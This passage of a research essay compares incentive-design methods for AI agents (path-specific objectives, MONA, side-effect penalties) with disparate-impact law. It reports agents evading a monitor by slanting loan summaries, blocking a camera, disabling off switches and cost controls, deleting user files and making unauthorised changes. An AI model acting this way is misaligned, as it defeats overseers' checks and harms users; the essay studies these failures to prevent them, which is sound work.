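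An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and collects 9. Under Taylor's rule, the four actions score 10p, 5p, 10(1 − p) and 9(1 − p), where p is the probability that the button goes down. Destroying the button scores below making ten paperclips unless p is 1, when both score 0, because its only advantage was its effect on the button. But an agent that always made paperclips would make p equal to 1, and shutting down would then score higher. One that always shut down would make p equal to 0, and making paperclips would score higher. The only solution is to do each half the time, which makes p one half and gives both actions a score of 5.

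So the agent leaves the button alone, as Taylor intended, but it also achieves nothing. The score of 5 comes from combinations that never occur. When the agent shuts down, the button is up, and when it makes paperclips, the button is down, so the value is 0 in both cases.

A comment under the post describes another problem. Suppose the agent sees a coin land before it acts, and the button goes down exactly when the coin shows heads. If paperclips have value only when the button is down, and staples only when it is up, the agent should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails. But Taylor's rule draws the button's position from a separate run of events, so the coin carries no information about it, and the agent always makes whichever product is worth more. The commenter wanted an agent that reacts to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence it.

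*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, identifies a drawback of any such rule. A designer who cuts the link between the action and the variable has to choose some other distribution for the variable. Later work made that choice explicit.

### Delicate state and the incentive to control it

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. They call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

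A state can be subtle for different reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of people's beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, a penalty for tampering with it is unenforceable, because the tampering can remove the penalty. Sometimes the law forbids the goal, as when a trader sets out to move the price of an asset. The reason can also be a division of roles, as when a judge has to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A borrower's fear seems to count as subtle at least because nobody knows what value to assign it.

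To say that an agent has a motive to use such a state, Farquhar and his co-authors rely on the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues defined alongside the response incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Here pa is what the agent observes and U is its total utility. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else stayed as it is under the optimal policy. The definition isolates what the agent gains or loses through X alone.

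The diagram test for control incentives is simpler than the one for response incentives. The diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. For the letters, such a path runs through fear but not through lost sleep, so the agent can have a control incentive on fear but not on lost sleep. It also has no control incentive on the borrower's opinion of banks before the letter arrived, because its decision cannot change that opinion, even though it might gain a lot if the opinion were different.

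Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and maximises clicks. The diagram contains a path from posts through the user's opinions to clicks. The system might use this path by showing posts that make people emotional, if emotional people are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that it gets no reward for changing them.

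A worked case appears in the comments under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this construction. A site lines up five posts, and a reader sees each one only after clicking its link on the one before. The reader clicks a link to a cat post half of the time. For pandas the chance is 40 percent, but anyone who reads one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. The expected numbers of clicks are

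cats: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97

pandas: 0.4 × 5 = 2.

An ordinary system shows pandas. A system that scores posts against the reader's original opinions gives the panda series only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 ≈ 0.66, so it shows cats. It gives up half the available clicks because it gets no credit for making the reader fond of pandas. If the site had only panda posts, the reader would still end up fond of pandas under this system.

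### The path-specific objective

Everitt and colleagues' solution is a special case of a more general recipe, the path-specific objective. It counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted paths, and it takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action, which will serve as the point of comparison.
2. Work out how the delicate state would have evolved if the agent had taken the default.
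3. Score the real action with that value of the delicate state in place of the one the action would really produce.

To see why this removes the motive, write a for the real action, ā for the default, and Z_a and Z_ā for the delicate state that follows each of them. The whole advantage of a over the default splits into two parts:

U(a, Z_a) − U(ā, Z_ā) = [U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)] + [U(a, Z_a) − U(a, Z_ā)].

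In the first bracket, the action changes but the delicate state stays at its default value, so this bracket includes only effects along permitted paths. The path-specific objective omits the second bracket, in which only the delicate state changes. The designer can also drop U(ā, Z_ā), because it is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent maximises U(a, Z_ā).

Suppose the bank treats fear as delicate and makes its standard reminder the default. The reminder brings in $200 on average, and a letter that threatens arrest brings in $260. If the threat frightened people no more than the reminder does, it would bring in only $190, because it explains less clearly how to pay. So the threat's $60 advantage is a $10 loss along permitted paths plus a $70 gain through fear. Under the path-specific objective, the threat scores 190 and the reminder 200, so the agent sends the reminder without the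 bank having to specify how bad fear is.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long way, take the short way, or barge the person into the river, with these rewards:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1, and the game ends | 1, and the game ends |
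| Short way | nothing happens | 10, and the game ends |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls in | nothing happens |

The ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, which earns 0 + 10 = 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is classed as delicate, and the objective calculates reward as if that position stayed at its current value. Because the person still counts as being on the path, the short way earns nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

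The agent can still respond to a change that has already happened. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the current value is "in the river", the short way scores 10, and the agent takes it. The researchers tested this by giving the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by mistake. It then used the open path and averaged 1.43. They also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, which represents what the designer cares about. On that measure the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the accident-prone agent 0.9.

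A designer could write the penalty into a game this small, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The example is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be, or has thought of barging. It also shows how narrow the ban is. Nothing in the objective gives the agent a reason to help someone it finds in the river, so it walks past to get its ice cream.

### Choosing the default

The default action was easy to overlook in the ice-cream example, but a bad default can ruin the objective. If the designer had made barging the default, the objective would have scored the short way as though the person were already in the river, and the agent would have kept trying to walk down a blocked path.

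Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to fill in the delicate state. The most principled is to simulate what would happen if some trustworthy policy were in charge. A designer who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves. The crudest option is to freeze the state at its current value, which is reasonable if it changes little. Whichever the designer picks, the value must not depend on what the agent does, or the forbidden path opens again. It may depend on what the agent has seen, however, which deals with the coin and the shutdown button. A simulated policy that starts from a coin showing heads leads to a pressed button, so the agent makes paperclips. (This follows from the definition; Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss the case.)

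A trustworthy default policy may not be available. If the bank's existing letters already frighten people and the designer uses them as the default, the agent will have no incentive to change how afraid anyone is, but it will choose its letters as though everyone were already afraid. Somebody has to decide what counts as normal treatment of a borrower, because the causal diagram doesn't specify it.

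What to declare delicate matters at least as much. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method in two small games. In one, a player who is strong 90 percent of the time and otherwise weak must either defend or retreat. An opponent watches and attacks anyone who retreats. The player gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Always defending, and so bluffing when weak, earns

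0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9,

while honest play earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Ordinary training therefore produces the bluff. With a path-specific objective that removes the player's influence on its opponent, only the 1 point for a suitable move is left, and the player learns to be honest.

In the other game, the player sees a hidden number and reports it to someone who then bets on it, and the player gains only through that bet. The same method therefore removes everything the player could be rewarded for, and the player learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues compare this method with a shield, a check during training that rejects any policy that deceives and keeps a known honest one until it finds a better honest one. The shield found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a definition of deception and a safe policy to start from. It also checks every possible situation, which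 is feasible only in tiny games.

The bank would face the same problem if it declared all of a borrower's beliefs delicate. The agent would then get no credit for writing a clearer letter, because a clearer letter works by changing what the borrower believes. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is closer to the shield, because it bans false statements but leaves collectors free to inform people. That seems the better model when permitted and forbidden influence pass through the same part of the diagram, but it requires a test for falsehood, which a path-specific objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

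### Estimating an effect that nobody can observe

Even with a good default, the bank has to work out U(a, Z_ā), which it cannot observe directly because no borrower receives one letter and feels the fear that another would have caused. Experiments can still supply the average effect for a single step, but not over several steps, at least without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

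Suppose a letter prompts a borrower to ring the bank. The call helps to arrange a payment, which is a permitted path, but it also affects how frightened the borrower will be when the next letter arrives, which is a forbidden one. To score the first letter, the bank needs to know what would happen if the call helped to arrange the payment but had no effect on the borrower's reaction to the next letter. Randomising letters can't produce that combination. A designer can set the two effects separately in a simulation, but with real borrowers the bank has to make assumptions about people that it cannot fully test.

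Every approximation that Farquhar and colleagues propose removes the control incentive, even when it is inaccurate, because the agent's action cannot influence the value that the designer puts in. An error may lead the agent to choose badly, but the agent still gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a case in which the manipulation survives anyway. In a scheme taken from a real patent, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To stop this, a designer declares the player's ranking of weapons delicate and holds it at its original value. But a player who loses to someone with a mace also learns a little about how to fight with a mace. Ranking and skill change together in all the data, so the system can predict purchases from either.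 If it relies on skill, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps sending opponents with maces.

As in the postcode problem, the permitted variable carries the influence of the forbidden one, but here at the other end of the diagram. Researchers behind the original construction replied in the comments that a missing incentive had only ever meant that controlling the variable was not a subgoal, not that the agent would leave it alone. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that of an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. He seems to be right, since the theorem describes an agent whose objective follows the edited diagram, whereas a learned model of purchases may not separate the variables as the designer drew them.

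### Tests on language models

Language models make the estimation problem worse, since nobody has a simulator of everything a piece of text might do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid the estimate altogether. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what training gives credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with an immediate reward and with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

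r_MONA = r_I + r_A.

The overseer must base the judgement r_A on foresight, not on what actually happens afterwards. Under the path test, the agent has a control incentive over the current state and its current rewards, but not over later states or rewards. In effect, the method treats the whole future as delicate and lets the agent plan only through what the overseer expects.

One of their experiments closely resembles the bank's problem. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or refuses it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

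With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to slant its summaries. In one pair of transcripts, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The summary says she has a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she is Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she is English. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, so nationality was causing its decisions. The MONA model scored roughly as well as is possible without nationality, and the change made no difference to it. Both results held across five training runs.

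In this experiment, a rule about what means the model could use enforced a rule about what reasons it could act on. Nationality could affect the decision only through the wording of the summary, and ordinary training rewarded slanted wording because it made the later decision more accurate. Once training gave the summary step no credit for the later decision, slanting the summary no longer earned any reward.

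The overseer's independence was essential. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the slanting came back, because summaries that leaked nationality to the frozen copy led to better decisions. MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to impress the overseer, and it does nothing about misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. It also excludes any strategy that works for reasons no overseer can foresee. The researchers proposed MONA for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

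It is still unclear how good the overseer must be. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the original environments, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, agents given ordinary training used this trick in 91.5 percent of games. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never used it, and they completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent of games. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with ones that had to learn what to approve of. The best of these also prevented the trick, but its agent did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of games. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

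It would be simpler to tell a language model which means are off limits. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that had to keep a computing job running could ask for an extension or disable the cost controls that were about to stop the job. Each task had eight versions, two of which permitted the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Telling the model that success was critical had little effect. But blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut could finish the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more runs out of 210.

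A written ban on a means seems to hold fairly well when the agent has another way to do its task, and less well when obeying the ban would make it fail. In principle, a path-specific objective should hold up better in the second case, because it gives the agent no credit for what the forbidden means achieves. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any, so their results don't show whether it does.

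### Harm without a motive

All these methods remove a motive to change the delicate state, but they don't keep it from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a third condition, stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. They know of no way to prove that a system is stable, although one bad example can prove that it isn't.

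The researchers simulated a recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, adapting earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Users click on articles that match their tastes, come back more often after good recommendations, and grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The researchers declared tastes delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win users by being good. They ran each method 100 times and measured how far tastes had moved from their starting point.

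All three ways of filling in the delicate state slowed the drift in users' tastes, and the simulated policy slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which swaps recommenders between groups of users during training, reduced the drift at first but later increased it, because it eventually made the recommendations more accurate.

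Better engineering would not remove the accurate recommender's side effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A system with no incentive to influence the user's politics would still radicalise the user by recommending accurately. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for variables that an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise", and gives a test for it on the diagram. A designer can use the test to spot the side effect, but removing the control incentive will not prevent it.

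Discrimination law had a similar gap in *Griggs*, where a ban on reasons did not help the Black workers because the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact filled that gap. Under that doctrine, the recommender would be judged by whether its accuracy justifies the drift and whether another system could be nearly as accurate with less drift. No source draws this comparison, but it fits the experiment well because a recommender with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change anyone's tastes but still changes them.

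It would be hard to copy the legal solution, though. The Court in *Griggs* could compare how many Black and white men had finished high school, and nobody doubted which group was harmed. Farquhar and colleagues could score what the designer really wanted in their ice-cream game, but not for their recommenders, because they did not know what tastes the users ought to have. That difficulty, which led them to call tastes delicate, also makes it hard to write a rule about outcomes. A penalty on side effects can limit how much tastes change without ranking them, but it would treat a user who had learned something the same as one whom the system had misled.

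## The case for judging outcomes

A recommender that radicalises a user simply by being accurate has no forbidden reason and uses no forbidden means, so neither kind of ban applies to it. A rule on outcomes does, because it covers the harm however it came about. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the postcode one, in which a lender's model learns that people who shop at certain stores or hold accounts at certain banks default more often. The model works as the lender intended and nobody means to discriminate, but its decisions still differ by race.

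Agents also cause unintended harm outside discrimination. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks. In one, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. An agent prevents a second copy by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. Leading agents completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without the damage that the researchers were checking for. Checking only whether an agent completed the task can therefore miss the damage. The figures don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because the researchers searched for wordings that had already led weaker agents to do it. A rule-writer would have to foresee that an agent might empty the source file in order to ban it, but a rule against losing the user's data covers every action with that result.

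Chen and colleagues found the damage with programs that inspect the files after the agent finishes, so they didn't have to work out what the agent was trying to do. This is a large advantage where intent is hard to establish. Banks and colleagues think a test of discriminatory intent becomes unworkable, and perhaps incoherent, when a complex AI system makes the decision.

A bank can run a model on 100,000 old applications before using it to make any loans, so it can find a gap in outcomes early. With a new loan officer, a gap appears only after many decisions, which was one argument for banning certain reasons instead of judging outcomes. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that a firm has information during development that nobody can recover later, and they want regulators to make firms use it.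 Liability for outcomes gives firms a reason to do so. Under the federal guidelines of 1978, an employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to validate it with a costly study, so employers had a strong incentive to avoid a disparity.

### Three properties of algorithms

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that disparate impact suits algorithms better than the human judgement it was built for, because algorithms are consistent, replicable and what the paper calls "flat". Most legal scholars, by contrast, think that algorithms make discrimination law harder to enforce.

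An algorithm applies the same criteria with the same weights to everyone, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the time of day. A language model's answers vary, but it draws them from a fixed distribution, so the pattern over many applicants is stable. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which language models' scores for about 361,000 résumés showed consistent racial and gender disparities.

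Replicability means that an investigator can run the algorithm again with altered inputs, which helps at every step of a claim. The worker can measure the disparity, and the employer has to defend particular features and weights instead of "holistic judgment". Either side can also test a feature's effect by removing it and retraining the model, whereas they can't test the effect of a manager's belief this way.

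An algorithm is one model with one set of inputs and one set of weights, so a worker can name it as the "particular employment practice" that Title VII requires a plaintiff to identify. This is harder with a manager's decision, which mixes stated criteria with mood, bias and office culture, any of which could produce a disparity by itself.

Kim and Eisler contrast this with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). Three women sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. Local managers at some 3,400 stores had broad discretion over pay and promotion, and the women said the managers used it disproportionately in favour of men. The Court accepted that a policy of leaving such decisions to managers can be the basis of a disparate-impact claim. But it did not let the women sue as one class, because it thought so many managers were unlikely to use their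 discretion in the same way without some common direction.

The ruling concerned only whether the women's claims raised a common question. Kim and Eisler acknowledge this in a footnote, though their main text describes the ruling as a finding that there was no identifiable practice. The contrast between managers and a scoring model still holds. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2011), the Court said that a company-wide testing procedure could have supplied the common question if it produced disparate results. A scoring model looks much more like such a test than like thousands of managers, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal court has already called one AI screening system a "unified policy".

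Kim and Eisler answer the usual objection, that nobody can see inside a neural network, by arguing that "human cognition is the original black box" and that courts designed disparate impact for decisions whose inner workings they could not observe. This seems right for the first step of a claim, because a worker needs only the model's inputs and outputs to prove a disparity. It is less clear for the second step, where the employer has to justify the practice.

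Another law professor, Pauline Kim, argued in 2017 that disparate impact, as courts had applied it, was a poor fit for data-driven decisions. The early cases concerned written tests based on a theory of what skills a job needed, whereas a model trained on whatever data is available is not based on such a theory. If an employer could justify a model by showing that its scores correlate with some measure of performance, almost any competently built model would pass, because training finds such correlations. Kim and Eisler expect the opposite, that an employer who cannot explain its model will struggle to prove it necessary. The statute never defines necessity, so it does not settle which prediction is right. Pauline Kim proposed adapting the doctrine rather than abandoning it.

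### The missing data

Few claims against algorithms have succeeded, which is odd if algorithms are so easy to challenge. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, or which of several algorithms in a chain rejected them. Even those who know see only their own result, and one rejection cannot show a disparity between groups.

They propose three reforms:

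- Courts should let civil rights groups test algorithms with invented applicants, as they have long let testers pose as home-seekers under the Fair Housing Act.
- Employers, lenders and landlords should have to report the results of their algorithms by protected group.
- Regulators should have a right to audit aggregate results, without access to source code or trade secrets.

The first reform may help less with disparate impact than with disparate treatment. If testers send the lending agent pairs of applications that differ only in race, they will find nothing, because the agent never sees race and the postcode stays the same. To measure disparate impact, they would need many invented applicants whose incomes and addresses are distributed like those of real applicants. The bank is better placed than any outsider to know that distribution.

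In lending, outcomes are hard to report by race because federal rules generally forbid creditors to ask applicants about their race, except for home loans. Those rules help enforce a ban on using race as a reason for a decision, but they also remove the data needed to enforce a limit on racial disparities. Lenders can estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates may hide or exaggerate a disparity.

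Banks and colleagues also defend disparate impact as the main framework that can address unintended disparities, but they doubt that better data will be enough. They say the framework is weak and getting weaker because its legal basis varies by statute and is open to constitutional challenge. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. That opinion does not bind courts, but it makes federal enforcement against the lending agent unlikely for now.

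Models can sort people into groups that no statute lists, such as the users of a certain web browser. An outcome rule that covers only protected groups would miss a harm concentrated on such a group, and perhaps nobody could identify the group until after the harm.

### Agents with tools, memory and updates

Kim and Eisler assume a model that keeps its weights fixed after training and turns one set of inputs into one output. This describes the lending agent's scoring job quite well. They do not discuss agents that use tools, keep notes and receive updates, so any claim about how far the three properties extend to such agents is an inference.

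Suppose the lending agent keeps notes. On Monday, three borrowers from one street default, and the agent records that the street is risky. On Tuesday, it refuses an applicant whose file is identical to one it approved on Sunday. The agent is still consistent if its notes count as part of the input, but then hardly any two applicants have the same input, so few can be cleanly compared.

An agent's behaviour can also depend heavily on context. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 9.4 percent when the item to be changed stood alone and 22.1 percent when it belonged to something larger, such as a recurring series of meetings. This difference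 is only an association, and the benchmark measures breaches of permission, not harm. Still, an auditor who tested the agents only on isolated items would probably have underestimated how often they make unauthorised changes.

Replicability now depends on record-keeping. To rerun Tuesday's refusal, an investigator needs the agent's notes, the results its tools returned and the version of the model from that day. Updates also blur the statistics. Imagine that the agent approves half of one group all year, and that its approval rate for another group is 45 percent until an update in July and 30 percent afterwards. The ratios are 0.9 and 0.6. If applications arrive evenly, the ratio for the whole year is

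0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75,

which describes neither version.

Flatness is probably weakest as a description, because a loan decision may combine the agent's score with a fraud check by another company and a loan officer's review. It may still hold legally, since the 1991 Act lets a court treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements. A bank that saves the agent's state can still copy and rerun the agent, which Wal-Mart could not do with its managers. A regulator who wants the advantages that Kim and Eisler describe would have to require banks to save that state.

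### Penalties on side effects

The nearest technical counterpart to disparate impact is a penalty that lowers an agent's reward when it changes the world more than it needs to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They want an agent that walks around a vase in its way but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible. But breaking the vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain, while the eggs are worth the whole reward for the omelette.

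Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. They give it some auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but which serve as gauges. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The attainable-utility penalty is then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

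and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here is how this might work for the script that merges two files. One auxiliary goal requires the first file in its original form, which takes some effort to recover after the merge, and the other requires the source file. The numbers are invented.

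| Action | Task reward | Value of goal 1 | Value of goal 2 | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Merge, then empty the source file | 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 / 20 = 0.6 |
| Merge, and check for an earlier merge | 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 2 / 20 = 0.1 |

With λ = 0.5, emptying the file scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the check scores 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the agent leaves the source file alone. If λ is below 0.2, it empties the file. If λ is above 9, it does nothing, because even the careful option is penalized for making the change the user requested to the first file.

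Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough, so the designer did not need a long list covering everything worth protecting. They tested the method in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds laid out like a board game. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner where the crate got stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The best version of the penalised agent avoided all three. They think the random goals work because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve many others.

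The penalty also counts gains in ability. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from doing so, and did not in the experiments.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to larger simulated worlds and found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) are less optimistic in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They argue that where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost everything the agent does incurs a heavy penalty, so a designer has to choose between an agent that does nothing and one with a penalty too weak to prevent real harm. They also object that side effects can be neutral or good, and that an agent cannot tell which ones are harmful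 without some account of what people value.

### Choosing a measure

That last objection applies to outcome rules in general. Someone has to decide what to measure and what to compare it with, and for discrimination there are at least three reasonable measures. A lender could approve the same share of each group. It could make errors at the same rates for each group, both in refusing people who would have repaid and in approving people who will default. Or it could approve borrowers so that those it approves repay equally often whatever their race.

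Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 in group 1 and 60 in group 2 would repay. Each lender in the table below passes one test and fails the others. Each cell lists the figure for group 1 first.

| Lender | Approved | Refused, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default | Repayment rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 60 / 60 | 29% / 20% | 15% / 30% | 95% / 80% |
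| Equal error rates | 76 / 62 | 10% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 95% / 87% |
| Equal meaning | 80 / 40 | 10% / 40% | 40% / 10% | 90% / 90% |

A cleverer lender could not pass all three. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, a the share of those people whom the lender approves, and b the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Its approval rate for the group is

ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

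Equal error rates mean that a and b are the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, their approval rates can be equal only if a = b, meaning people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. Approved borrowers in each group then repay at that group's p, so the third test fails.

Banks and colleagues conclude that there will rarely be a single adverse impact to measure, and that disparate-impact doctrine gives little guidance on how to weigh one disparity against another. A partial answer is that courts have traditionally compared selection rates, and they use the gap only to decide whether the employer has to justify itself. Raghavan and Kim stress that neither falling below the four-fifths line nor staying above it settles a case. An imperfect measure does limited damage if it only starts an inquiry. Selection rates are also easier to obtain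 than measures that depend on repayment, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The reply fails if a developer uses the measure as a training target, which is Raghavan and Kim's main worry. In the earlier example, a lender approved 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another, for a ratio of 0.6. If the lender discouraged 80 of the second group's weakest applicants from applying, it would approve 60 of 120, and the ratio would rise to 1 without any additional loans.

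### Choosing a baseline

Disparate impact compares one group with another under the same practice, which gives it a baseline. A rule limiting how frightened borrowers may become has no such comparison, so it needs another baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the usual baseline in work on side effects is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

The choice of baseline affects what the agent does. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the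 vase breaks in the baseline.

Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to put the vase back. But it can also remove good reasons to undo something. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it, but under this baseline the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door. They consider the problem unsolved and add that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the agent is driving on a highway. The bank's letters may be a milder case, since a borrower who hears nothing about a missed payment can end up much worse off than one who gets an alarming letter.

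### Weighing without justifying

Disparate impact law centers on the employer's justification for a practice and the worker's chance to respond with a less discriminatory alternative. A side-effect penalty usually has no stage at which anyone gives reasons. The closest equivalent is weighing the penalty against the task reward, as when the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs.

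That comparison handles alternatives fairly well. The agent considers every action available to it, so it finds the way around the vase without anyone proposing it. But any reward counts as a justification if it is large enough. If the bank sets a large enough reward for each dollar its agent collects, frightening borrowers counts as "necessary" under the formula. A court can ask whether the employer's purpose is legitimate, but the formula includes no such check on the reward. This is a weakness because the method is meant for cases where the designer has got the reward wrong. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ as the designer's degree of doubt about the reward, which is different from a judgement about how bad the side effects are.

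The penalty also doesn't account for who bears the harm. It adds up changes in the agent's own ability to achieve auxiliary goals, so a borrower's distress adds to the penalty only if it gets in the way of one of those goals. Distress that falls entirely on one racial group adds no more than the same amount spread evenly. Disparate impact has nearly the opposite limitation, since it would not cover a lender that frightened everyone equally.

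A designer could add a justification step, for instance by making the agent stop and ask a person whenever the penalty passes a threshold. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes close to this. Its method can make deferring the agent's default action, and it strengthens the penalty after each bad outcome until such outcomes are as rare as the user requires. But the method adjusts the penalty automatically, so no one has to argue that a particular side effect was worth it.

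## The case for treating outcomes only as evidence of a forbidden reason

A lender that is liable for racial gaps in its approvals has to keep track of race, which it must ignore under the ban on disparate treatment. Critics of disparate impact think this conflict is fundamental. They argue that if workers can sue an employer over racial gaps in hiring, the employer's safest course is to prevent those gaps by deciding who gets a job partly by race. They would therefore abolish liability for outcomes alone. A disparity would still matter in court, but only as evidence that the employer had a forbidden reason and hid it.

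In 2009 one justice suggested treating outcomes only as evidence of a forbidden reason, and by the summer of 2026 this was the federal government's official view. The view matters for AI agents because correcting a model's outcomes usually requires someone to distinguish between the groups the model is supposed to ignore.

### The New Haven exams

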